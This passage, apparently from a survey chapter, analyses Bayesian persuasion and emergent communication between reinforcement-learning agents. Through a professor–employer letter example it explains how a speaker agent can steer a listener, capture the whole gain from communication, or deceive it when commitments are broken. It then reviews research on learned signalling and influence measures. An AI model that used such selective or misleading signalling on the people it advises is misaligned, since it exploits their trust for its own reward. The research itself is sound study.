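for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′. This is the obedience constraint. The product *P*(*s*) φ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the state is *s* and the speaker recommends *a*. The bracket is what the listener gains in that state by doing *a* instead of *a*′, and it may be negative in some states. The sum adds these gains and losses over all the states in which the listener might receive the recommendation. Dividing it by the total probability of the recommendation turns each product into *P*(*s* | *a*), the listener's belief about the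 state once it has heard *a*. The constraint therefore requires that, given this belief, *a* does at least as well on average as *a*′.

The speaker's expected reward and all the constraints are linear in the probabilities φ(*a* | *s*), so finding the best scheme is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

The constraint also ensures that a rational listener that knows the scheme and the prior does at least as well on average with the channel as without it. If *a*₀ is the action the listener would take without the channel, substituting *a*₀ for *a*′ and summing the constraints over all recommendations shows that obeying every recommendation earns at least as much on average as always taking *a*₀.

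### A professor and an employer

The standard illustration is a professor who writes recommendation letters to an employer. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which a third of the candidates are strong, the rest are weak, and only the professor knows which are which. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong candidate, −1 for a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for every hire.

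Without letters, hiring a random candidate gives the employer an average payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the employer hires nobody and both it and the professor get 0. If the professor reports honestly, the employer hires exactly the strong third of candidates, and both get an average of 1/3 per candidate.

Now let the professor recommend every strong candidate and a fraction *q* of the weak ones. The obedience constraint for "hire" is

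(1/3)(1) + (2/3) *q* (−1) ≥ 0,

which holds as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The constraint for "don't hire" always holds, because every candidate without a recommendation is weak. The professor's reward is 1/3 + 2*q*/3, which rises with *q*, so the best choice is *q* = 1/2. Of 300 candidates, the professor then recommends all 100 strong ones and 100 of the 200 weak ones, and the employer hires all 200.

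| Professor's scheme | Share of candidates hired | Professor's reward | Employer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty (*q* = 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A quarter of the weak recommended | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Half of the weak recommended | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

No other scheme gets the professor more than 2/3. The employer can always earn 0 by hiring nobody, so it won't accept a scheme under which it hires more weak candidates than strong ones. Since only a third of the candidates are strong, it hires at most two thirds of them.

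At exactly *q* = 1/2, the employer neither gains nor loses by following a recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent listener does what the speaker prefers. Lin and colleagues instead let the professor choose a *q* slightly below 1/2. If *q* is 0.49, the employer hires 100 strong and 98 weak candidates out of 300 and strictly prefers to follow the recommendations, though its profit is only 2.

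The professor loses nothing by reporting that a candidate is weak, since the employer wouldn't have hired that candidate anyway, but gains a hire by raising the employer's belief that a candidate is strong to 1/2. The listener's beliefs must still average to the prior. Here the employer gives two thirds of the candidates a 1/2 chance of being strong and the rest no chance, which averages to the prior of 1/3.

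This averaging limits how far the professor can steer the employer. If a share *p* of the candidates is strong and *p* is below 1/2, the professor can get at most a share 2*p* of the candidates hired. If one candidate in ten is strong, for example, at most 20% are hired. If *p* is above 1/2, the employer would hire everyone even without letters, so the professor does best to reveal nothing.

The professor's power comes from commitment. Without it, the professor is like the speaker that earns reward only when the listener walks to blue, and both sides get 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker with full commitment gains at least as much as it could in any other communication game with the same rewards. A professor with less power to commit can therefore get at most 2/3.

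With the professor's best scheme, the employer follows every recommendation and does no better or worse than it would with no letters. Because it does no worse, this isn't manipulation by the definition used here. But the letters could have been worth 1/3 per candidate to the employer, and the professor takes all of that gain. An observer who checked only whether the listener obeys, or whether it loses by obeying, would miss this.

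The speaker doesn't always capture the whole gain from communication. In the line example, the speaker's best scheme reveals the goal exactly, so the listener benefits too. The professor can capture the whole gain because the employer has only two actions, and the best scheme leaves the employer indifferent between hiring and rejecting, which it would have done without the professor's message.

### When the promise or the prior is wrong

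The listener's protection depends on the speaker keeping its promise. Lin and colleagues call this commitment the most controversial assumption in the theory. The usual defence is that a speaker who meets a long series of listeners has a reputation to protect. But this works only if listeners can learn how the speaker treated earlier ones. Otherwise the professor can announce that half of the weak candidates will get a recommendation and then recommend them all. An employer that believes the announcement hires everyone and gets −1/3, while the professor gets 1. This is manipulation, because the employer does worse than it would have done with no messages.

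Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations in which commitment is realistic. Prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, schools publish grading policies, and researchers register drug trials before enrolling patients. A trained speaker with a fixed policy is in a similar position, provided the listener can find out what the policy is.

Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank publishes a report, but with some probability a political leader replaces it with any message the leader likes. A firm then decides how much to invest without knowing whether the report was replaced. Suppose, similarly, that the professor's official letter is sent with probability *c*, and otherwise the professor replaces it with a recommendation. If *c* is 0.8, a fifth of the weak candidates get a recommendation through tampering. The professor can compensate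 by making the official letter stricter, so that weak candidates still get a recommendation half the time overall. This keeps the professor's reward at 2/3 as long as *c* is at least 1/2. Below that, tampering alone gives recommendations to more than half of the weak candidates, so the employer ignores the letters and the reward falls to 0.

A wrong prior can hurt the listener even when the speaker keeps its promise. Suppose the employer believes that 40% of the candidates are strong, but only a third are. Without letters, it still hires nobody. With letters, it calculates that it should follow recommendations as long as the professor recommends no more than two thirds of the weak candidates. If the professor announces that two-thirds rate and sticks to it, the employer expects to break even but actually gets 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. The professor gets 7/9, which is more than it could get under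 any scheme from an employer with the right prior.

A mistake in the other direction hurts the speaker. If the employer believes that only 30% of the candidates are strong, it rejects all of them under the scheme with *q* = 1/2, and the professor gets nothing.

### Listeners that have to learn the scheme

Agents in a shared environment seldom announce their policies. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a speaker that uses one fixed signaling scheme and a listener that has to infer it. The listener learns the true state after each round, counts how often each state occurred with each message, and uses these frequencies as its beliefs.

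The scheme that is best against an informed listener does badly here because it leaves the listener indifferent between two actions. In the letters example, suppose the employer has learned the quality of 25 recommended candidates and follows the next recommendation only if most of them were strong. With *q* = 1/2, each of the 25 was equally likely to be strong or weak, so the employer follows the recommendation only half the time. The professor's expected reward falls from 2/3 to 1/3, the same as honesty would have earned.

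With *q* = 1/4, two thirds of the recommended candidates are strong. The probability that most of the 25 were strong is then about 96%, and the professor's expected reward is about 0.48. Because the professor needs to be understood, he does better by recommending fewer weak candidates, which benefits the employer.

Probine and colleagues prove a general limit on what the speaker loses because the listener has to learn. If the speaker's rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss in round *k* is at most

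Σₘ √(*P*(*m*)/*k*) · ν(*m*)/*d*(*m*),

where *P*(*m*) is the probability of message *m*, ν(*m*) measures how uncertain the state remains after the message, and *d*(*m*) is the distance from the listener's correct belief to the nearest belief at which it would switch actions. The limit falls as rounds accumulate and tends to rise with the number of messages. With the professor's best scheme, *d* is zero for "hire", so the formula promises nothing.

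The researchers also applied the idea to a planner who warns people about incidents in a city. The planner wants people to stay far from an incident, but the people want to get close to the city centre without entering the affected area. When the alerts were optimised for people who had seen about 100 of them, two signals produced nearly all the planner's reward, compared with four in the scheme designed for fully informed people. The new alerts also made the best destination stand out more from the alternatives.

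The speaker may have to learn as well. In *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion*, Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) include a setting in which nobody knows the prior or the rewards at the start. No learning algorithm can then guarantee that the speaker's recommendations satisfy the obedience constraint in every episode. The average violation shrinks towards zero over time, and Turna et al. therefore assume that listeners obey throughout. But each listener acts only once, so an early one may lose by obeying and has no later rounds to recover the loss.

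Turna and colleagues prove that a speaker playing a series of similar persuasion games can learn faster in each one by starting from what worked in the others.

### Listeners with another source of information

The professor's power also depends on being the employer's only source of information about the candidates. Suppose 160 of 480 candidates are strong, and the employer gives everyone a test that three quarters of the strong candidates and a quarter of the weak ones pass. Without letters, the employer hires the 120 strong and 80 weak candidates who pass, for a profit of 40.

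If the professor knows how accurate the test is, the best scheme uses two kinds of letter. The professor gives one to 60 strong and 20 weak candidates, and the employer hires them all regardless of their test results. The professor gives the other to the remaining 100 strong and 300 weak candidates, and the employer hires the 75 strong and 75 weak ones who pass. The employer makes 230 hires, up from 200 without letters, but its profit is still 40. The test guarantees the employer the profit it could have earned without letters, but the professor again gets all the gain from the letters.

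The second letter is a conditional command, "hire if the test is passed". The revelation argument still applies, but each message must now recommend an action for every result the listener might see.

In practice the speaker may not know what else the listener has learned. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, give the example of a sales platform whose customers also read an independent review site. The platform sees what customers buy but not what they have read. Vurankaya and Topcu prove that a speaker can still learn to persuade a listener with two possible actions.

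Their method would let the professor learn the employer's test from hiring decisions alone. The professor writes letters of gradually increasing strength. When a letter raises a candidate's chance of being strong to 25%, the employer starts hiring candidates who pass the test. At 75%, it also hires those who fail. The professor can work out the test's accuracy from the positions and sizes of these two jumps in hiring, and then write the two kinds of letter described above.

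Over *T* rounds, the speaker's total shortfall compared with a speaker that knew the private source from the start grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. The result requires the speaker to know the prior, both sides' rewards and the number of different private signals, and the computation time for the final scheme grows exponentially. Still, it shows that a listener can't rely on keeping its other sources secret, because its actions reveal them.

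Listeners may also have to choose between sources. In *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021), each agent receives signals from several sources and picks one to act on, so a speaker that controls one source must first make its signal worth picking. Obedience in this model includes that choice of source, and Zhang and Zhu find that the speaker can't bring about every pattern of behaviour it might want.

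### Listeners that can refuse

So far, we have assumed that the listener treats each decision as if it were the last. Lin and colleagues point out that an employer that cares about the future may reject every candidate, hoping to make the professor more honest later, even when the letters satisfy the obedience constraint. Under the professor's best scheme, the employer loses nothing by doing this, because it earns an average of 0 whether it obeys or refuses. The professor loses an average of 2/3 per candidate when the employer refuses.

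The obedience constraint therefore no longer settles what a rational listener will do. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that finding the speaker's best scheme against a far-sighted listener is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems efficiently. They suggest that the speaker should satisfy the constraint by a clear margin, so that refusing costs the listener something. (In their experiments, learning agents reached all three classic outcomes of the letter game, depending on the training method.)

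Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, treat the problem as a negotiation. If the employer follows the letters, the professor gets (1 + 2*q*)/3 and the employer gets (1 − 2*q*)/3. These payoffs add up to 2/3, so the choice of *q* divides a fixed sum between them. If the employer ignores the letters, both get 0, as when negotiations break down.

Seen this way, the professor has two advantages, knowing the candidates' quality and making the first offer. In the standard theory, the professor commits first and the employer can only accept or refuse. This is much like an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. A rational employer accepts almost any offer. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change this if the professor always moves first. In the last round, the employer accepts because there are no later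 offers to influence. Refusing in the round before therefore achieves nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Suppose instead that the employer commits first, announcing that it will follow the letters only if the scheme gives it at least as much as the professor gets. The only such scheme is full honesty, which gives each of them 1/3. The professor still has the same private information but now gets half as much as before.

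The employer's commitment needs to be as credible as the professor's. If the professor ignores the announcement and chooses *q* = 0.4, the employer gets 1/15 per candidate by giving in and 0 by refusing. Refusing makes sense only if it leads to better offers later, which can happen only if the professor can still change the scheme and expects to keep dealing with the same employer.

Lin and colleagues remove the advantage of moving first by letting both sides declare their policies at the same time and revise them until neither changes. They call the result a joint commitment. Many pairs of policies could be stable in this sense, so a further principle is needed to choose one. One candidate is John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the breakdown point. In the letter game this product is (1 − 4*q*²)/9, which is largest at *q* = 0, so Nash's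 solution also leads to full honesty.

Lin and colleagues tested the bargaining account with language models told to act as rational, self-interested players. When the same side made every offer, the proposer averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67 with OpenAI's o3. When the two sides took turns, the side whose offer was finally accepted averaged 0.49, well above an equal share of 0.33. They ran each version only 12 times and had selected o3 because it reproduced known solutions to similar games. The results are therefore better evidence for the reasoning behind the account than for how agents trained on their own rewards will behave.

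## What happens when speaker and listener both learn?

The theory of persuasion assumes that the speaker announces its scheme and that the listener can work out what each message means. Neither assumption holds when the speaker and listener are neural networks that start with random choices and both learn. Lin and colleagues studied this case in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

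### Markov signalling games

The model is called a Markov signalling game. At each step, the speaker observes the full state *s* and the listener's observation *o*, and sends a message *m*. The listener receives only *o* and *m*, and takes an action *a*. The state and action determine both rewards and the probability of each next state. The speaker can only send messages, which don't directly affect either reward, so the game is cheap talk repeated over many steps. The two rewards may differ in any way, but the speaker's extra information must matter to the listener's reward. Otherwise, the listener would have no reason to attend to the messages.

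On their project page, Lin and colleagues illustrate the game with two selfish pirates on one ship. The helmsman steers but doesn't know where his island is. The navigator has a map but can't steer, and wants to reach a different island. The navigator can direct the ship to his own island, detouring to the helmsman's island when it is close. The helmsman then reaches his island more often than he would by wandering, so he keeps following directions.

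### Learning through the listener

How should the navigator's network adjust its messages? The usual method, called policy gradient, treats a message like any other action and makes it more likely if high reward followed it. The speaker's parameters move in the direction

E[*Q*(*s*, *m*) ∇ log φ(*m* | *s*)],

where φ is the signalling scheme, *Q*(*s*, *m*) is the speaker's expected total reward after sending *m* in state *s*, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Lin and colleagues object that the listener's action doesn't appear in this formula. They replace it with the signalling gradient,

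E[*U*(*s*, *a*) (∇ log φ(*m* | *s*, *o*) + ∇ log π(*a* | *o*, *m*))],

where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the speaker's expected total reward after the listener takes action *a*. The added term, with the listener's policy π, pushes the speaker towards messages that make the listener more likely to take actions the speaker profits from. Without it, they argue, the update is biased.

That argument is too strong if the listener's policy is fixed. Suppose the employer hires 60% of candidates after symbol 1 and 20% after symbol 0, and the professor sends symbol 1 for a fraction *q* of the weak candidates. The professor's average reward on a weak candidate is 0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which rises by 0.4 for each unit of *q*. Policy gradient gives the same 0.4, the difference between the average rewards after the two symbols (0.6 and 0.2), because *Q* already includes the effect of the listener's behaviour.

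The added term can be understood as a second estimate of the same slope. Lin and colleagues replace the choice between symbols with a smooth approximation during training, so gradients can flow from the listener's network back into the speaker's, as in DIAL. The speaker then learns how the listener would have responded to slightly different messages, not just how much reward followed the one it sent. That extra detail can be valuable over a long sequence of moves.

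Neither update accounts for what the listener will learn next. If the professor recommends more weak candidates, recommendations become less reliable, and the employer will gradually stop hiring after symbol 1. To include this effect, the speaker would have to calculate how its messages change the listener's later updates. Lin and colleagues give the necessary term in an appendix but leave it for future work.

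### Why a listener might stop obeying

In theory, a speaker that can only recommend actions does as well as one with any larger vocabulary. Lin and colleagues argue that this result doesn't help when both agents learn. With as many messages as actions, each message recommends one action, and the listener can only obey or ignore it. Early in training the recommendations are close to random, so the listener loses by obeying them. It learns to ignore the channel, the speaker's messages stop having any effect, and learning ends in babbling, an outcome the paper calls inevitable.

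In the letter game, the slide begins with an untrained professor, which sends symbol 1 for half of the strong candidates and half of the weak ones. Neither symbol carries any information, so the employer learns to reject everyone, as it would without letters. From then on, both symbols earn the professor 0, so its reward gives it no reason to prefer either.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to let messages describe the state, for instance by giving the speaker as many messages as there are states. Several messages can then lead to the same action, or to different mixtures of actions, so one bad message need not make the listener distrust the rest. They compare this redundancy to making a neural network larger than the task requires, which often makes learning easier.

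The mechanism is plausible, but the choice between obeying and ignoring is less stark than they suggest. Listeners in their game choose actions probabilistically, so a listener can follow a recommendation 60% of the time and adjust from there. A larger vocabulary also doesn't make early messages more accurate, and a random description of the state is no more useful than a random order.

### What the extended constraint requires

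The obedience constraint from the theory of persuasion compares a recommended action with every alternative action. A message that describes the state recommends no particular action, so Lin and colleagues compare the listener's responses to different messages instead. For every pair of messages *m* and *m*′, they require

Σₛ *d*(*s*) φ(*m* | *s*, *o*) Σₐ [π(*a* | *o*, *m*) − π(*a* | *o*, *m*′)] *W*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0.

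Here *d*(*s*) replaces the prior and is how often state *s* occurs under the agents' current policies. *W*(*s*, *a*) is the listener's expected total reward after taking action *a* in that state. The bracket is the difference between the listener's responses to *m* and *m*′. So when the speaker sends *m*, the listener must do at least as well on average by responding to *m* as by acting as if it had received *m*′. Lin and colleagues prove that the speaker's best scheme under these constraints earns it as much as its best scheme under the original ones.

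In the letter game, let the employer hire with probability *h*₁ after symbol 1 and *h*₀ after symbol 0. If the professor sends symbol 1 for every strong candidate and a fraction *q* of the weak ones, the constraint for symbol 1 becomes

(*h*₁ − *h*₀)(1/3 − 2*q*/3) ≥ 0.

If the employer hires more often after symbol 1, *q* can be at most 1/2, the same limit as before. But if the employer ignores the symbols, *h*₁ equals *h*₀ and the constraint holds for any *q*. The constraint can therefore help keep two agents from falling into babbling, but it doesn't help them get out. It also holds if the employer hires everyone and so loses 1/3 per candidate, a mistake that only the employer's own learning can prevent.

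During training, the constraint works as a penalty. Whenever the left side is negative, the algorithm subtracts the shortfall, multiplied by a weight λ, from the speaker's objective. Suppose the employer hires after every symbol 1 and never after symbol 0. Each increase in *q* beyond 1/2 then adds as much to the shortfall as to the professor's reward, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if λ is greater than 1. The designer chooses λ in advance. Lin and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight automatically, but fixed weights worked better.

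### What the speaker has to know

To calculate these updates, the speaker needs the listener's observation, its policy network and an estimate of its future rewards. That is a lot to know about an agent with different goals. Lin and colleagues reply that researchers often train agents together in a simulator, where all the data are available, and separate them afterwards. They treat the listener in training as a stand-in, and expect the trained speaker to be able to persuade any rational, self-interested agent.

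That last step is harder because the professor learned to use symbol 1 for strong candidates in some runs and symbol 0 in others. The employer in each run understood its own professor, but a new employer would not know which code its professor used. It would have to learn the code first, and a fixed speaker could not adapt to the employer in the meantime.

In Lin and colleagues' method, the training objective commits the speaker in place of a promise, although they also say that the method does without the commitment assumption. The speaker announces nothing, but when the employer hires after every recommendation, the professor always gets more reward by recommending more weak candidates, and only the penalty keeps *q* at 1/2.

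A speaker that looked further ahead might restrain itself. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) models a listener that chooses its responses only from what happened in earlier rounds. Such a listener never uses an announcement, so cheap talk and persuasion with commitment become equivalent. A speaker that accounted for the effect of past rounds on the listener would have a reason to keep its record good, but the signalling gradient leaves this effect out. Lin and colleagues conclude in their later work on bargaining that persuasion over repeated interactions is much less effective without an explicit commitment device.

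### Letters and apples

Lin and colleagues trained the speaker in the letter game in five ways: with policy gradient and the signalling gradient, each with and without the constraints, and with DIAL. All three outcomes known from theory appeared. The table gives the theoretical reward per candidate for each outcome.

| How the speaker learned | Outcome | Speaker's reward | Listener's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
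| Either gradient without constraints | Babbling, worst for both | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honesty, best for the listener | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with constraints | Best for the speaker | Just under 2/3 | Just over 0 |

DIAL's honesty is no evidence about self-interested speakers, because DIAL never uses the speaker's own reward.

The babbling result is also weaker evidence for the paper's central claim than it appears. Theory already predicts that a professor that can't commit will babble, however many symbols it has, and the professors that succeeded had only two symbols for the employer's two actions. So the letter experiment supports the constraints but does not test the larger vocabulary. If anything, it shows that learning agents can avoid babbling with one message per action.

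In the other experiment, the listener collects apples on a grid of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells. The grid always holds one red apple and one green apple, and when the listener takes one, a replacement appears at random. The speaker earns reward for red apples and the listener for green ones. At every step, each agent receives a penalty based on the listener's distance from the apple that agent wants. An episode lasts 50 steps, so every detour towards a red apple leaves the listener less time to collect green ones. The listener sees only its own position, while the speaker sees everything. A message has the same form as one layer of the speaker's view of the grid, such as the layer that marks an apple, so there are far more possible messages than the four moves available to the listener.

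The signalling gradient greatly improved the speaker's results on these grids, whereas in the letter game the improvement had come from the constraints. Each curve comes from at least 15 runs with different random seeds, including the runs that failed. Lin and colleagues used the large vocabulary throughout, so these experiments don't show how well a speaker limited to naming moves would have done.

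The experiments on the smaller grid also varied what the listener could see. The speaker earned most when the listener saw nothing, less when it saw its own position, and least when it also saw the green apple. This fits the theory, in which a listener with its own information is harder to steer.

It is less clear how much the listener gained. Lin and colleagues mainly measure success by the speaker's reward, and for the larger grid they plot only that reward and the sum of both agents' rewards. They use the sum to argue that a somewhat deceptive speaker need not harm overall welfare, but the sum can rise even when one agent's reward falls.

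The listeners also gave little weight to future rewards. According to the project page of Lin and colleagues, the experiments used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward one step later counted for a tenth as much and a reward two steps later for a hundredth. Later runs worked with values up to 0.8. Even so, none of these listeners had much incentive to refuse now in order to get a more honest speaker later.

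### Whom the constraint serves

For more patient listeners, Lin and colleagues suggest a safety margin. They require the sum of the constraint's left sides over all pairs of messages to be at least ε. If we consider only the recommendation to hire, for simplicity, the constraint becomes 1/3 − 2*q*/3 ≥ ε, where the left side equals the employer's average profit. With a margin of 0.1, the professor can recommend at most 35% of the weak candidates, the employer earns 0.1 per candidate, and the professor's reward falls from 0.67 to 0.57.

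They measured honesty as the absolute difference between the probability of sending symbol 1 for a strong candidate and for a weak one. This is 1 for an honest professor, 1/2 for the professor's best scheme and 0 for babbling. Honesty rose with both the margin and the weight λ. It levelled off once the margin passed about 0.15 or the weight about 3.75, by which point the professor was very honest.

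Without a margin, the constraint mainly makes the speaker more effective. In the letter game, it raises the professor's reward from 0 to nearly 2/3 and barely changes the employer's. It stops the professor from recommending so many weak candidates that the employer would lose by hiring on a recommendation, but the professor also needs that limit, because otherwise the employer would ignore the recommendations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is fairly weak and leaves the listener at a disadvantage. Their project page describes the aim as manipulating the listener's behaviour, although a listener that follows an obedient scheme does no worse than without the channel.

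A margin gives the listener a share, but its stated purpose is to make the speaker credible. Probine and colleagues found stricter letters useful for the same reason when the employer has to infer the scheme. The speaker's designer chooses the size of the margin. A designer interested only in the speaker's reward would pick the smallest margin that keeps the listener following, which may be far less than the listener could get by bargaining.

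### Later tests

In a follow-up, *Joint Design of Information and Action in Markov Signaling Game*, 石, 华 and colleagues (2024) keep the constraints but let the speaker act as well as send messages. They report that their extended algorithm did better than the methods they compared it with.

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) tests the claim about dictated actions more directly. The speaker can only recommend actions, but it commits to a scheme for 50 candidates at a time, and the listener sees the scheme. In the letter game, the professor soon settled on recommending all the strong candidates and 45% of the weak ones, or on the same code with the symbols swapped. Over 100 trials, the average reward was 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the employer. One message per action is therefore enough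 for learning agents when the listener knows the scheme, but this does not show that it would be enough when the listener doesn't.

They also used a 10-by-10 grid with diamonds and apples, where the listener wanted the apples. The speaker already knew the best moves for itself and for the listener, and learned only how often to recommend each kind. The listener learned when to follow a recommendation. When it didn't follow one, it walked to the nearest apple in view, or moved at random if it saw none. The table gives the listener's average reward per episode.

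| What the listener sees | No speaker | Speaker wants only diamonds | Speaker wants only apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only neighbouring cells | −20.8 | −6.3 | 53.7 |
| Up to five cells in each direction | 11.7 | 35.3 | 53.7 |

The listener did better following a speaker that had no interest in apples than wandering on its own. When this speaker saw only neighbouring cells, it typically recommended only moves that served itself, and the listener collected about 69 diamonds and 15 apples per episode. That was only about a fifth of the gain the listener would have got from a speaker that shared its goal. When the speaker could see further, the listener got more than half. These figures depend on the simple rule the listener used on its own, although Sreenivas and Larson found similar trends with another rule.

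They then let the speaker demand a share of the listener's reward, which the listener could accept or refuse. This often made the advice more useful to the listener, because the speaker now gained from apples too. With a speaker that valued apples and diamonds equally and a listener that saw only neighbouring cells, the number of apples rose from 53 to 59 per episode. But the listener's reward fell from 33.2 to 5.5, because the speaker took most of the reward from the apples.

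In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train both agents in the game where the speaker wants the listener to stop slightly to the right of the goal. Vague codes can be stable in this game without commitment. The agents came close to the best equilibrium, with as much communication as theory permits. This is evidence that self-interested learners don't generally tend to stop communicating.

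In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a learning speaker with a listener that always responds optimally to the speaker's current scheme. They divided the line into 21 positions and began with the case where both agents want the same thing. Even when the speaker started out babbling, all 1,000 runs ended with at least 98% of the benefit of full information. If the speaker happens to send a message slightly more often for goals on the left, the listener immediately stops slightly further left when it receives that message. This raises the speaker's reward for using the message for those goals, so the initial difference grows.

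When the speaker wanted the listener to stop 0.1 or 0.2 to the right of the goal, no code lasted. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the game's equilibria is stable under this kind of learning. In their simulations, the speaker used one message for all the goals near the right end. For the others, it kept learning to send the message for a goal further right, and the listener kept changing how it interpreted the messages. Both agents still earned more than in the best equilibrium, because at any moment the messages distinguished most of the goals.

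Such a code may survive because the listener adapts quickly. Calvano and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that if the listener adapted more slowly than the speaker, the speaker would be responding to habits the listener had already begun to change. The speaker might then exaggerate more and more until its messages meant nothing. Condorelli and Furlan's listener also had to learn by trial and error, and the code survived, so a listener needn't respond perfectly from the start for communication to last.

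## How can control be told apart from cooperative communication?

A lasting code shows that two agents respond to each other, but not who gains. An employer that hires everyone the professor recommends responds to the letters in the same way whether it earns 1/3 per candidate or nothing. Researchers who train agents can at least replay a situation with a different message, or train the same agents again without a communication channel, which is rarely possible with people or animals.

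### Signals that nobody hears

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if the messages it sends over an episode depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message changes its expected course of action compared with a message of zeros. Both definitions are loose, and most agents with a communication channel satisfy them to some degree, so the degree matters more than whether an agent satisfies them at all.

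An experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows that signalling can persist even when nobody listens. Two agents played a game with a new table of payoffs in each round. Both saw the whole table, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action. A measure of this link, which is zero when messages predict nothing, reached about 0.2 with two actions per agent and about 0.5 with four or eight.

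The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before it reached the partner. The link between what an agent sent and what it did next was still just as strong. This was because the network used the same layers to choose actions and messages. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the message output tended to do the same, even when the researchers didn't train it. When they used separate networks for actions and messages, the link almost disappeared.

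In the original pairs, changing a message had practically no effect on the partner's action in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. These agents signalled without listening, so an observer who looked only at the speaker would have concluded that they had a language.

Counting how often each symbol comes before each of the listener's actions can also mislead. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to "action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. The counts then show no connection, although the listener uses the message every time. In the terms of Chen's game, this method can detect commands but misses reports, whose effect varies with what the listener sees.

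### How far a message moves the listener

The remedy is to hold the listener's observation fixed and change only the message. Lowe and colleagues developed a measure that does this, and so, at about the same time, did Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The version of Jaques and colleagues compares the listener's policy after message *m* with its message-free policy π(*a* | *o*), averaged over messages. The influence of *m* is

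Σₐ π(*a* | *o*, *m*) log₂ [π(*a* | *o*, *m*) / π(*a* | *o*)].

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as the message makes unlikely actions likely.

Take an employer that hires with probability 0.9 after symbol 1 and 0.1 after symbol 0, and a professor that sends both symbols equally often. The message-free policy is to hire with probability 0.5. The influence of symbol 1 is therefore

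0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits,

and symbol 0 has the same influence. If the employer always obeyed, each symbol would have an influence of 1 bit. If it hired with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the influence would be only 0.03 bits.

Rare messages can have much more influence than common ones. If the professor sends symbol 1 for one candidate in ten and the employer always obeys, symbol 1 has an influence of 3.3 bits and symbol 0 only 0.15. The average, weighted by how often the professor sends each symbol, is 0.47 bits, which is the mutual information between message and action.

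If the professor sends the same symbol for everyone, the measured influence is zero whatever the employer does, because the policy after that symbol is also the average policy. An experimenter could instead compare the policy with the listener's response to a blank message. But Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs badly, so a blank may disrupt a listener even if the messages never gave it any information. To find out how much a channel helps, they recommend training the agents from scratch without one.

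### Rewarding speakers for influence

Jaques and colleagues used influence as a reward. Groups of five agents played two games in which individual greed hurts everyone. In both games, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and it can give up 1 to reduce another agent's reward by 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and they don't grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare.

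At each step, every agent also sent a symbol that the others received one step later. The network had separate outputs for moving and for sending symbols. The movement output learned only from the game reward. The symbol output learned from α times the game reward plus β times the influence of the agent's symbol on the others' next actions.

Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents with only the communication channel, and their group's total reward was higher for most of training. By the end, that total was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents without a channel. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the part of the agent that sends messages got no reward from the game and was rewarded only for influence. In Harvest, the best setting had α = 1 and a β of about 4.8.

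These figures come from the best settings in a random search, with five runs each. Jaques and colleagues also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The group total is misleadingly high in those runs because fewer pickers leave more apples to grow back.

Jaques and colleagues hypothesize that a speaker that learns only to be influential must still send useful information, because the listener can ignore its messages. The part of the listener's network that chooses moves learns only from the listener's own game reward, so it should respond only to messages that help it earn more. The hypothesis doesn't extend to influence through physical actions, which may not be cooperative.

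Two findings fit this argument. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, so listeners seemed to respond selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents more influenced by messages also tended to earn more (correlation 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a setting that makes networks learn well could make agents better at both collecting apples and using messages. They also compare agents with one another, not with what the same agents would have earned without messages.

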